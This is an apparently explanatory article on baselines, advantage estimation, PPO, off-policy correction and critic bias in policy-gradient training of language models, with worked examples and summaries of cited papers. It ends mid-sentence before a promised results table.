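# Baselines, advantage estimates and relative credit in policy-gradient training

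## How reward changes a policy, and what a baseline is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Policy-gradient methods do this by directly adjusting the probabilities of actions. Their basic algorithm dates from the 1980s and early 1990s, and they are now a standard way to train language models. The model writes responses to a prompt. A reward model trained on human preferences scores them, or a program checks their answers, and the training algorithm then makes those responses more or less probable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert traces the early popularity of training on human feedback to policy-gradient algorithms.

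Whether a response should become more probable depends on how its score compares with the usual score. Eleven points is a good result if ten is usual, but a poor one if twelve is. Most policy-gradient algorithms therefore subtract a reference number, called a baseline, from the score before using it. The baseline may be a running average of past scores, the prediction of a second network, or the average score of other responses to the same prompt. Each sample's contribution to the update raises its own probability if it scored above the baseline and lowers it if it scored below. However, the choice of baseline does not change the average update over many samples, provided the baseline does not depend on the action being scored.

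### Policies, returns and values

The smallest useful case is a system that chooses once among three actions and then receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability. A neural network usually produces these probabilities from logits, one raw score z(a) for each action a, by way of the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

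The action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising one action's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

In longer tasks, the state s is the situation in which the system acts. The return is the total reward that follows an action, and many algorithms discount it by multiplying each later reward by a further factor γ between 0 and 1. The value V(s) is the average return the policy gets from state s. The advantage A(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, minus V(s). The advantages in any state sum to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities, because they are deviations from a mean. Training algorithms cannot observe V(s) directly, so many train a second model, the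 critic, to predict it.

### The REINFORCE update

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the update rule from which later policy-gradient algorithms descend. The aim is to raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(a) r(a). Its gradient with respect to the network's weights is

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a).

In this form the gradient is of little practical use, because the sum runs over every action and the system has tried only one. A rule of calculus repairs this. Since ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a), one can replace ∇π(a) with π(a) ∇log π(a):

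∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a).

Each term is now weighted by π(a), the probability of drawing that action, so the sum is an average over the policy's own choices. A single draw gives an unbiased estimate of that average. The system samples an action, receives the reward, and updates its parameters in proportion to r(a) ∇log π(a). The gradient ∇log π(a) is the direction that increases the sampled action's probability fastest, and the reward scales the step.

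Williams's rule has one more ingredient:

change in weights = η (r − b) ∇log π(a),

where η is the learning rate and b is the baseline. He called the rule REINFORCE, an acronym in which r − b appears as the "offset reinforcement". A reward above the baseline makes the sampled action more probable, and a reward below it makes the action less probable.

The derivation holds only for on-policy sampling, in which the samples come from the policy being updated. If another policy chose the actions, that policy's probabilities would weight the average, and the formula would need a correction.

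### Why a baseline leaves the expected update alone

Subtracting b removes the term b ∇log π(a) from every update. Its average is

Σ π(a) b ∇log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a)
= b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities sum to one before and after any change in the weights, so their gradients sum to zero. The baseline b can therefore be any size, and it can vary with the state, the prompt or the history of training. Williams discussed using a running average of past rewards as the baseline. He proved that, with one learning rate for all weights, the average weight change equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward, whatever the baseline.

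His condition is that the baseline b must be independent of the sampled action, given the weights and the input. The proof relies on this to take b outside the sum. If the baseline were a different number b(a) for each action, the leftover term would be Σ b(a) ∇π(a), which is generally not zero. For example, if each action's baseline were its own reward, every difference between reward and baseline would be zero and the policy would never change. If the best action's baseline were then raised slightly above its reward, the only updates would make that action less likely. A milder form of the problem arises in practice when an algorithm averages the rewards of several responses to one prompt and includes the response it is scoring. Lambert notes that leaving that response out of its own average keeps the estimate exactly unbiased.

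### Three actions with rewards 10, 11 and 12

Suppose a policy chooses X, Y and Z with probability one third each, and the rewards are always 10 for X, 11 for Y and 12 for Z. The value is 11, so the advantages are −1, 0 and +1. The gradient of the sampled action's log probability is 1 − π(a) with respect to its own logit and −π(a) with respect to the logit of any other action a. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives the resulting update, in which the sampled action's logit moves one way, the other logits move the opposite way in proportion to their probabilities, and the changes sum to zero.

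With a learning rate of 1, the changes are as follows.

| Sampled action | Baseline 0: change to X, Y, Z | Baseline 11: change to X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| X (reward 10) | +6.67, −3.33, −3.33 | −0.67, +0.33, +0.33 |
| Y (reward 11) | −3.67, +7.33, −3.67 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Z (reward 12) | −4.00, −4.00, +8.00 | −0.33, −0.33, +0.67 |
| Average | −0.33, 0, +0.33 | −0.33, 0, +0.33 |

With baseline 0, every sample makes the chosen action more likely, even if it is X, the worst one. With baseline 11, sampling X makes X less likely, sampling Y changes nothing, and sampling Z makes Z more likely. The average update is the same with either baseline. X still becomes less likely on average with baseline 0, because samples of Y and Z together lower its probability slightly more than samples of X raise it.

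The bottom row follows a general formula. Averaging the change to the logit z(a) over all the actions the policy might have sampled gives two terms. The first, π(a)(r(a) − b), comes from the occasions when the policy samples a itself. The second, −π(a)(V − b), comes from the −π(a) that enters every update whichever action the policy samples. Adding them,

π(a)(r(a) − b) − π(a)(V − b) = π(a)(r(a) − V) = π(a) A(a).

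The baseline cancels, leaving probability times advantage, here −1/3, 0 and +1/3. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity as a lemma. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for tasks with many states, which multiplies the same product by a weight for how often the policy visits the state.

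Even without a baseline, the expected update depends on how each action's reward compares with the average. This is because softmax probabilities sum to one, so rewarding every action equally leaves the policy unchanged in expectation, and only differences from the mean have an effect. The baseline determines how the update from a single sample reflects that comparison.

The choice of baseline strongly affects how noisy the updates are. In the example, the single-sample change to X's logit has 331 times more variance with baseline 0 than with baseline 11, so estimating the average update equally precisely would take 331 times as many samples. Reducing this variance is the textbook reason for using a baseline. There are other reasons, because each update also changes the policy that supplies the next sample. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction* that two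 baselines with equal variance can still lead to different learning trajectories.

The formula also implies that an action's expected change scales with its probability, so an excellent action that the policy almost never takes gains very little in an average step. An action's advantage depends on the policy as well. If the policy in the example comes to choose Z nearly every time, its average reward rises toward 12, and Y's advantage falls from zero to nearly −1 even though Y still earns 11.

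In a real network, the same weights produce the logits for every state, so an update made in one state also shifts probabilities in others. Zabounidis and colleagues study a case where this is harmful. Penalizing an action in states where it is useless also suppresses it in a state that the system has not yet reached, where the action is needed.

### Language models and outcome rewards

A language model fits the same scheme with more steps. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the softmax runs over the whole vocabulary. A response is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. The REINFORCE update therefore becomes (R − b) times the sum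 of ∇log π over all the tokens, where R is the reward for the response. Lambert treats the whole response as the unit to optimize, which is why training of this kind normally uses no discounting (γ = 1).

In much of this training R is an outcome reward, a single number for the entire response, often 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The value of a prompt is then its pass rate p, the probability that the current policy answers it correctly. With that value as the baseline, a correct response counts for 1 − p and an incorrect one for −p. A correct answer therefore gets +0.1 on a prompt the model solves nine times in ten, and +0.9 on one it solves once in ten. An outcome reward does not show which tokens led to it. Williams also covered this case, with one reward at the end of an episode of many steps. He reported that learning was especially slow there, which did not surprise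 him because the rule spreads credit or blame evenly over all the preceding steps.

### Proximal policy optimization

Plain REINFORCE uses each batch of samples for one update and then discards it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted several updates from each batch without letting the policy run away from the data. Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio ρ between the probability the current policy gives a sampled action and the probability it had when the policy produced the sample. For each action it maximizes

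min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ),

where Â is an estimate of the advantage, and clip holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2. At the first update on a batch ρ equals 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. After that, an action with a positive advantage stops receiving a push once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and an action with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. If the ratio has drifted in the wrong direction, the clip does not apply and the gradient can still pull it back. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The version with no clip or other restraint averaged −0.39, dragged below zero by a very bad result on one task.

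PPO estimates advantages using a critic, which is trained alongside the policy to reduce the squared error of its predictions. For language models, the critic is usually another copy of the model, trained to predict a value at every token, as Lambert describes. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a replacement for PPO's clip and also presents PPO as using a learned value function to estimate advantages. GRPO, a popular related method, drops the critic and compares several responses to the same prompt.

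### Entropy and pass@k

Two measures describe what training does to the spread of a policy's behavior, as distinct from its average score. Entropy is the average of −log π(a) over the policy's own choices:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

A policy's entropy H is log 3, about 1.10, when it chooses among three equally likely actions. If one action takes 98% of the probability and the other two take 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.11, and a policy that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero. Low entropy is a problem only if the favored action is not the best one, because the policy then seldom samples anything that could correct it. PPO therefore allows for an entropy bonus in its objective. Williams had earlier mentioned experiments in which an entropy term helped some networks search. Zabounidis and colleagues derive how the bonus changes the expected logit update. A bonus of weight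 β adds β(−log π(a) − H) to the advantage in the product π(a) A(a). This term is positive for actions with probability below e^(−H) and negative for more likely ones. It is zero when all actions are equally likely, so the bonus would not change the first expected step in the three-action example.

The second measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a prompt is correct. For independent samples it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single response is correct. If p is 10%, pass@1 is 10% and pass@8 is about 57%. Two models with the same average pass@1 over many prompts can have different average pass@k. One model may solve every prompt half the time, while another always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%, but the first has an average pass@8 above 99% and the second has one of 50%.

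## What a baseline changes besides variance

In the three-action example, a well-chosen baseline sharply cut the variance of the updates without changing their average. Much of the research on baselines looked only for the baseline that minimizes this variance. That baseline generally differs from the value, and a policy trained with it can end up worse than one trained with a baseline that leaves more variance in the updates.

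### The baseline with the least variance

Write w(a) for the squared length of the gradient ∇log π(a). The variance of a one-sample update, summed over all the weights, is

E[ w(a) (r(a) − b)² ] − ‖∇J‖²,

where E averages over the policy's own choices. The second term does not depend on b and the first is quadratic in b, so a plot of variance against the baseline is a parabola. Its lowest point is at

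b* = E[ w(a) r(a) ] / E[ w(a) ].

The minimum-variance baseline, b*, is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to actions with a larger gradient. Chung and colleagues credit the formula to Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) and to Peters and Schaal (2008). The variance of the gradient estimate is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*, so the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε give equal variance.

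The value V is the plain average of the same rewards, and it equals b* only when w(a) and the reward are uncorrelated. In the three-action example, w(a) is the same for all three actions while they are equally likely, so b* and V are both 11. Suppose the policy later chooses Z 98% of the time and X and Y 1% each. Sampling a near-certain action barely changes the logits, so w(a) falls to about 0.0006 for Z, compared with 1.94 for X and Y. This lowers b* to about 10.5, while V rises to 11.97. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the value the variance-minimizing baseline, a simplification that is wrong in cases like this one.

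Practitioners use the value V anyway, mostly because a critic or an average of past rewards can estimate it with little computation. In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) consider b* impractical for language models because it requires a separate gradient norm for every response.

A baseline that also depends on the action could follow the rewards more closely and might reduce variance further. Such a baseline generally biases the average update, so methods that use one have to compute or estimate the bias and correct for it. Several such methods appeared between 2016 and 2018, with reports of faster learning. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker et al., 2018) then found that, on common benchmarks, learned action-dependent baselines did not reduce variance more than an ordinary state-dependent baseline. The paper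 traced the reported gains to implementation details that differed from the published methods.

### Natural gradients and early commitment

To find out whether variance decides how learning goes, Chung and colleagues compared baselines on opposite sides of b*, which have the same variance. They mainly used the natural policy gradient. An ordinary gradient step treats all changes in the logits alike, although the same change can shift the probabilities a lot when the policy is spread out and hardly at all when it is nearly deterministic. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the step by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the policy's probabilities. For a softmax with one logit per action, sampling a then changes that action's logit by

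η (r(a) − b) / π(a)

and leaves the other logits alone.

On average, each logit changes by η (r(a) − b). This change lacks the factor π(a) that makes ordinary updates slow for rare actions, and with exact gradients the policy approaches the best action exponentially fast. With sampled gradients, the update divides by π(a), so the logit of a sampled action that had a probability of 1% changes by 100 times η (r(a) − b). The logit of an action that is already almost certain still changes by about η (r(a) − b) each time the action is sampled, whereas the ordinary update would multiply that step by 1 − π(a), which is close to zero.

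The first test was a three-armed bandit, a one-step choice among three actions, with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy gave these actions probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. Chung and colleagues plotted fifteen runs for each baseline. With b* − ½, the policy quickly became nearly deterministic, and some runs settled on the action worth 0.7. With b* + ½, every run ended at the best action, although some took longer. Some runs with b* also ended at the action worth 0.7, while every run with the value as the baseline reached the best one.

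A low baseline leads to what Chung and colleagues call committal behavior. If b is below most of the rewards, r(a) − b is usually positive, so the update makes whichever action the policy draws more likely. The policy then draws that action more often, and its probability rises again. With a high baseline, most updates lower the probability of the drawn action, so the policy keeps trying other actions for longer.

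The minimum-variance baseline can be low enough to cause this. For the natural gradient, w(a) is proportional to 1/π(a)², which gives b* = Σ (r(a)/π(a)) / Σ (1/π(a)). Suppose the policy in the bandit has reached probabilities of 10%, 85% and 5%. Then b* is about 0.35, so drawing the second action, whose reward is 0.7, makes that action more likely. The other two logits do not move, so their probabilities stay in the ratio two to one, and b* settles near one third if the policy keeps drawing the second action. Each of these draws therefore raises the second action's logit by an amount that does not shrink toward zero, and the action's probability approaches 1 so fast that the policy may never draw anything else.

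Chung and colleagues prove that in this bandit the natural gradient with b* has a positive probability of converging to a suboptimal policy. They also prove that with a different baseline, which gives larger variance, it converges to the best action with probability 1. This baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, here between 0.7 and 1. Every update then makes the best action more likely, because drawing it raises its probability and drawing either of the others lowers the probability of the action drawn.

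In a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of −1 makes r − b positive for both actions, so each draw of the worse action makes that action more likely. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs got stuck on the worse action, in order of increasing step size. For this bandit, Chung and colleagues prove that lowering b* by more than 1 leaves a positive probability of ending on the worse action. Shifting b* by less than 1 in either direction still gives convergence to the better action.

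They also tested a grid of four rooms, where nearby goals gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 and the farthest gave 1. The policy's entropy fell faster with low baselines, and with b* − 1 the policy got stuck without reaching any goal in the time allowed. Policies trained with high baselines earned more reward but stayed too random to become fully optimal.

### Why the value works as a baseline

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) later proved that the natural gradient does reach the best policy if the baseline is the value. After t steps, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible reward is O(1/t), meaning at most a constant times 1/t.

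Lower variance cannot be the reason, because the average squared size of the update grows without limit as some action's probability approaches zero, with or without a baseline. Without one, the average is Σ r(a)²/π(a). Subtracting the value V changes the numerators to (r(a) − V)² and adds only terms that stay bounded.

The proof depends instead on how fast the policy can concentrate on one action. Suppose the policy keeps drawing a suboptimal action a. The probability that it does so forever is the product of π(a) over all the steps. If 1 − π(a) shrinks sufficiently faster than 1/t, for example like 1/t², the product is positive and the policy can fail to ever draw the best action again. If 1 − π(a) shrinks no faster than 1/t, the product is zero and the policy eventually draws another action.

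With no baseline and positive rewards, each draw adds at least a fixed amount to the action's logit, so 1 − π(a) falls exponentially. Subtracting the value V makes the steps shrink as π(a) approaches 1, because V approaches r(a). For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference r(a) − V is at most 1 − π(a), so the logit grows only like log t and 1 − π(a) falls no faster than 1/t. In the 10%, 85%, 5% example, V is 0.695, so the second action's reward of 0.7 exceeds the baseline by 0.005, compared with 0.35 when the baseline is b*. Once the policy has drawn the best action often enough, V rises above 0.7 and the second action starts to lose probability.

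The proof uses the policy's exact value, which a critic can only estimate. Convergence can also be very slow. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action was worth about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. The policy started with 88% of its probability on the second-best action and took about eight million steps to move away from it.

### Ordinary gradients without a baseline

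In the ordinary softmax gradient, the factor 1 − π(a) shrinks an action's step as the action's probability approaches 1. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that this is enough for convergence in a bandit without a baseline. With a small constant step size, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, and the expected gap from the best action's reward shrinks as O(1/t). A baseline improves the constants in their bounds by reducing the range of the numbers that multiply the gradient.

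In their simulations, a baseline could also hurt. When the best of ten actions started at a probability of 2% or 3%, using the average of past rewards as the baseline made learning slower than using no baseline. The policy mostly drew one mediocre action, so the baseline settled near that action's reward, and the rare draws of the best action earned only slightly more than the baseline.

*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence proof to any constant step size. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward gives another bandit with the same best action, and the theorem allows rewards of either sign, so it also covers any fixed baseline. The ordinary gradient therefore cannot stay stuck forever, even with the baseline of −1 that trapped the natural gradient.

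The paper's own simulation shows why "forever" matters. It used four actions and ten runs at each of several step sizes. All the runs with step sizes of 1 and 10 converged quickly, but after a million steps, one of the ten runs with a step size of 100 and three of the ten with a step size of 1,000 were still far from the best reward. Chung and colleagues had also seen policies trained with ordinary gradients linger near a bad action when the baseline was negative.

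For bandits whose policy has a separate logit for each action, the baseline has the following effects.

| Gradient and data | Average update | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | no effect | no effect |
| Ordinary gradient, on-policy samples, fixed baseline | no effect | no effect in the limit, but the path and its length change |
| Natural gradient, on-policy samples | no effect | can decide which action wins |
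| Samples from another policy, with no correction | changes it | can decide which action wins |

These guarantees apply to the tabular case, where each action's logit is a separate parameter. A network computes all its logits from shared weights, which can prevent training from reaching the best action whatever baseline is used. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple form of sharing, in which each logit is a weighted sum of two fixed features of the action. In one example with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, gradient ascent reaches the best action from every starting point. When the features of the two middle actions are swapped, it never reaches the best action from some starting points. This failure occurs with exact gradients, which a baseline cannot affect. The paper recovers the convergence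 guarantees when some weighted sum of the features ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards and the features meet further conditions. Nobody can check such conditions for the possible responses of a large language model.

The other obstacle is that training runs are short. One of the language-model comparisons by Hao and colleagues lasted 500 updates, while the bandit simulations could stay on a plateau for millions of steps. In 500 updates, a model can sample only a tiny fraction of its possible responses. A proof that the baseline does not affect the eventual endpoint is therefore of little use for predicting the model when training stops, because that model depends on the path training took.

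### Data from another policy

Training a language model often involves off-policy data, which a different policy generated. Producing and checking responses takes time, so engineers let an older copy of the model generate them while the current copy trains, or use the same batch for several updates. Call the policy that generated the data μ and its average reward V(μ). The average change to a logit under the ordinary update is then proportional to

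μ(a)(r(a) − b) − π(a)(V(μ) − b).

When μ and π are the same, b cancels and the expression reduces to probability times advantage. Otherwise, lowering b by δ adds δ (μ(a) − π(a)) to the change. This term pulls the current policy π toward μ, the policy that generated the data, while raising b pushes π away from μ.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where this leads when μ stays fixed and each response has its own logit. If b is below V(μ) and no reward is below b, the policy converges to

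π(a) = μ(a)(r(a) − b) / (V(μ) − b).

When some rewards are below b, the responses that received them drop to zero, and the formula subtracts a common amount from the numerators of the other responses, then sets any negative results to zero.

Suppose the rewards for X, Y and Z are again 10, 11 and 12, and the data come from a policy that chooses them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. Its average reward is 10.55. With b = 9, training ends with probabilities of about 32%, 58% and 10%, which raises the average reward to 10.77 and doubles the share of Z. With b = 10, X disappears, Y gets 82% and Z gets 18%. If the new policy then generates data for another round, Z rises to 31%. With b = 10.55, the average reward of the data, Y takes all the probability. The resulting policy will never sample Z again, even though Z has the highest reward, because Z was too rare in the data.

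Arnal and colleagues prove that fewer responses survive training as the baseline rises, and that generally only one survives once the baseline reaches V(μ), the average reward of the policy that generated the data. No round of training lowers the average reward if the baseline is below V(μ), but at or above V(μ) a round can leave the policy worse than the one that generated the data. Repeated rounds reach the best response only if the baseline is low enough, though a very low baseline slows progress.

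This advice is for off-policy data, so it doesn't contradict the on-policy experiments of Chung and colleagues, where low baselines were the dangerous ones. On-policy, the pull toward μ averages to zero, leaving only the tendency of each draw to reinforce itself. Off-policy, μ stays fixed while π changes, so the same pull preserves responses that training would otherwise eliminate.

Importance weighting, which multiplies each sample by π/μ, restores the on-policy average and makes the baseline neutral again. For a long response the weight is a product of one ratio per token, and its variance typically grows exponentially with length. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) describes an alternative that replaces these weights with a KL penalty, subtracting β log(π/π_ref) from the reward, where π_ref is a reference policy. At the optimum of this objective, reward minus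 penalty is the same for every response the reference policy could produce. Subtracting the average then gives zero for each of these responses, so the policy doesn't change, whichever policy supplied the samples. This requires the baseline at the optimum to equal that shared value, so it can no longer be chosen freely.

Lowering the baseline by a small constant δ disturbs this balance, but it also discourages the policy from moving to responses whose rewards the data do not reveal, which the theory of learning from fixed data calls pessimism. Cao and colleagues show that the reduction is equivalent to adding δ times an imitation loss, the ordinary supervised objective of predicting the responses in the data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets Arnal and colleagues' method in the same way. Without the reduction, the guarantee requires data that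 cover every policy the training might consider. Lowering the baseline guarantees that the trained policy will perform nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, and δ can shrink as the number of prompts grows.

Arnal and colleagues also trained Llama 8B and Qwen 3B models on reasoning tasks and found that a conservatively low baseline worked best off-policy. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports another group's test of the lowered baseline on stale data. The method averaged 48.4% across seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%) and, by about three points, on a set of olympiad problems. It scored lower on the three sets from the AMC and AIME competitions, including AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%).

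### Raised and length-weighted baselines

Some methods instead set the baseline above the mean. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a rule by Garg and Venkatesh that uses the pass rate or a minimum acceptable reward as the baseline, whichever is larger. With a minimum of 0.2 and a pass rate of 5%, a correct response has an advantage of +0.8 instead of +0.95, and an incorrect one has −0.2 instead of −0.05. The average update is the same on-policy with a known pass rate, but individual updates push harder against failures, which kept the policy from settling early in the bandits. If every sampled response is wrong, this rule still lowers the probability of all of them, whereas subtracting the group's mean would produce no update.

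Some other baselines differ from the mean because they approximate b* with less computation. Hao and colleagues assume that the gradients of a response's tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size, so the squared norm of their sum, which is the response's gradient, is proportional to the number of tokens. The minimum-variance baseline is then an average of the rewards weighted by response length. If the token gradients all pointed the same way, the squared norm would grow with the square of the number of tokens, and the rewards should be weighted by length squared. If the gradients are partly correlated, the weights should be length raised to a power between 1 and 2.

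The choice of weighting can change the baseline substantially. Suppose two correct responses have 1,000 tokens each and two incorrect ones have 3,000 each. The plain mean reward is 0.5, weighting by length gives 0.25, and weighting by squared length gives 0.1. When long responses fail more often, weighting by length to reduce variance also lowers the baseline, which shifts weight toward reinforcing successes. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) applies the same variance calculation to single tokens and derives a separate baseline for each position in the response.

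Hao and colleagues compared their length-weighted baseline with GRPO, using fresh on-policy samples for both. The share of problems solved in one attempt differed by about half a percentage point or less on each of three mathematics benchmarks. The largest difference was in pass@16 on AIME 2025, 85.3% against 81.3%, or little more than one problem on a 30-problem exam. The GRPO runs also divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the baseline's effect.

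## Generalized advantage estimation and errors of the critic

Most of the baselines discussed so far assign one number to a whole response, whereas a critic predicts a value after every token. An algorithm can subtract these predictions from the return, as with any other baseline, and errors in them then leave the average update unchanged. It can also bootstrap, which means using a later prediction in place of rewards that have not arrived yet. Errors in that prediction bias the average update.

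### From one-step errors to a weighted sum

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined the two uses in a formula that PPO later adopted. Its building block is the one-step prediction error, a quantity that neuroscientists also use to model dopamine signals:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Here V is the critic's prediction, which is zero once the response has ended. If the critic is exact, the average of δₜ is the advantage of the action taken at step t. The algorithm can also wait for k rewards before it bootstraps:

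Â⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏ V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ).

This k-step estimate equals δₜ + γ δₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ δₜ₊ₖ₋₁, because every prediction in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages the estimates for all k, with weights (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on. The average simplifies to

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

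The mixing parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the one-step error remains. At λ = 1, with no discounting and a single reward R at the end of T steps, the sum telescopes:

[V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₃) − V(s₂)] + … + [R − V(s_T)] = R − V(s₁).

When λ = 1, all the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the return minus a baseline, so the average update is right however inaccurate the critic is. When λ is below 1, the predictions no longer cancel. Without discounting (γ = 1), an error of e in the prediction k steps ahead then changes the action's credit by (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹ e.

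A smaller λ introduces this bias but reduces variance. At λ = 1, an action's credit includes the luck of everything that happens after it, while a smaller λ replaces much of that luck with the critic's prediction. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than variance, because more samples do not remove it and it can lead training to a policy that is not even a local optimum. They still expected the lower variance to be worth the bias if the critic was reasonably accurate, since λ < 1 introduces bias only through the critic's errors. They tested the method on simulated robots learning to run and stand up.

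### A critic that overrates one state

Suppose a model answers a question in four steps and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first three steps don't affect its chance of success, which stays at 0.5 until the last step determines the result. At step 2, the model sometimes writes "this is a standard case". The critic correctly predicts 0.5 everywhere except after that phrase, where it predicts 0.9.

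In a response that contains the phrase and ends in a wrong answer, the four one-step errors are 0, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.5. GAE turns them into these advantages:

| Step | True advantage | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.50 |
| 2 (writes the phrase) | 0 | +0.40 | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.88 | −0.90 |
| 4 (wrong answer) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

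At λ = 0, the update wrongly strengthens the phrase and weakens step 3. At the two higher values of λ, it wrongly weakens the first three steps because they happened to come before a wrong answer.

Most of these mistakes cancel over many responses. When the answer is correct, the phrase's credit is +0.47 at λ = 0.95 and +0.50 at λ = 1. Averaged over correct and wrong answers, its credit is +0.40 at λ = 0, +0.02 at λ = 0.95 and zero at λ = 1. Step 3's credit averages −0.40 at every λ, but every possible third step gets the same penalty, so the penalty acts as a badly chosen baseline and its average effect is zero.

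The +0.02 does not cancel, because leaving the phrase out at step 2 does not receive it. It is small compared with the noise, which is about ±0.45 per response. However, the accumulated bias grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of that number. After about 500 responses containing the phrase, the accumulated bias is as large as the typical accumulated noise.

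An error in the critic therefore has a lasting effect if it differs between actions available in the same state. Errors that vary randomly across states largely average out, but those tied to a recurring feature of behavior, such as a turn of phrase or the length of a response, push the policy in the same direction each time. Training can still correct these errors. As the policy uses an overrated phrase more, the critic's training data includes more failures after it, and a critic trained on actual outcomes will lower its prediction toward 0.5. The correction fails if the critic learns mainly from its own later predictions, or if it cannot distinguish the overrated states from good ones.

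Stopping is a special case because a finished response has a real reward, while an unfinished one has a predicted reward. Suppose the critic's predictions for unfinished responses are all 0.3 too low. At λ = 0, the credit for continuing is the difference between two of these predictions, so the error cancels. The credit for stopping is the real reward minus one of these predictions, so it is 0.3 too high. This biases training toward short responses, and predictions that are too high bias it toward long ones. At λ = 1, the credit for either choice is 0.3 too high, so the error doesn't affect the comparison between them.

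### Long responses

With a single reward at the end and γ = 1, the reward has weight λⁿ in the credit of a token n steps earlier. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that at the customary λ = 0.95, this weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, for a token 100 steps before the end. The other 99.4% of the weight is on the critic's predictions, mostly those for the next few dozen tokens. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so nearly all of their credit would come from the critic. The setting came from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode.

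Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, where they trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems with standard PPO. The model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell as soon as training began, although the program checking the answers did not take length into account.

They traced the collapse to the way engineers usually initialize the critic, by copying a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise along the response, which makes the one-step errors positive, and the earliest tokens accumulate the largest positive advantages. If every possible token at a position received the same bonus, the bonus would cancel. But the stopping example suggests that a critic that underrates unfinished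 responses gives too much credit for ending them, and that this error does not cancel.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, VC-PPO, has two parts. It first trains the critic on responses from the frozen starting policy, before any policy training. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic, so that the final reward reaches every token undiminished, while keeping λ = 0.95 for the policy. The collapse in length disappeared after the critic's pretraining.

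Yue and colleagues added a λ that depends on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl).

With their α of 0.05, λ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Both teams tested their methods on problems from the AIME competition, with these results in percent:

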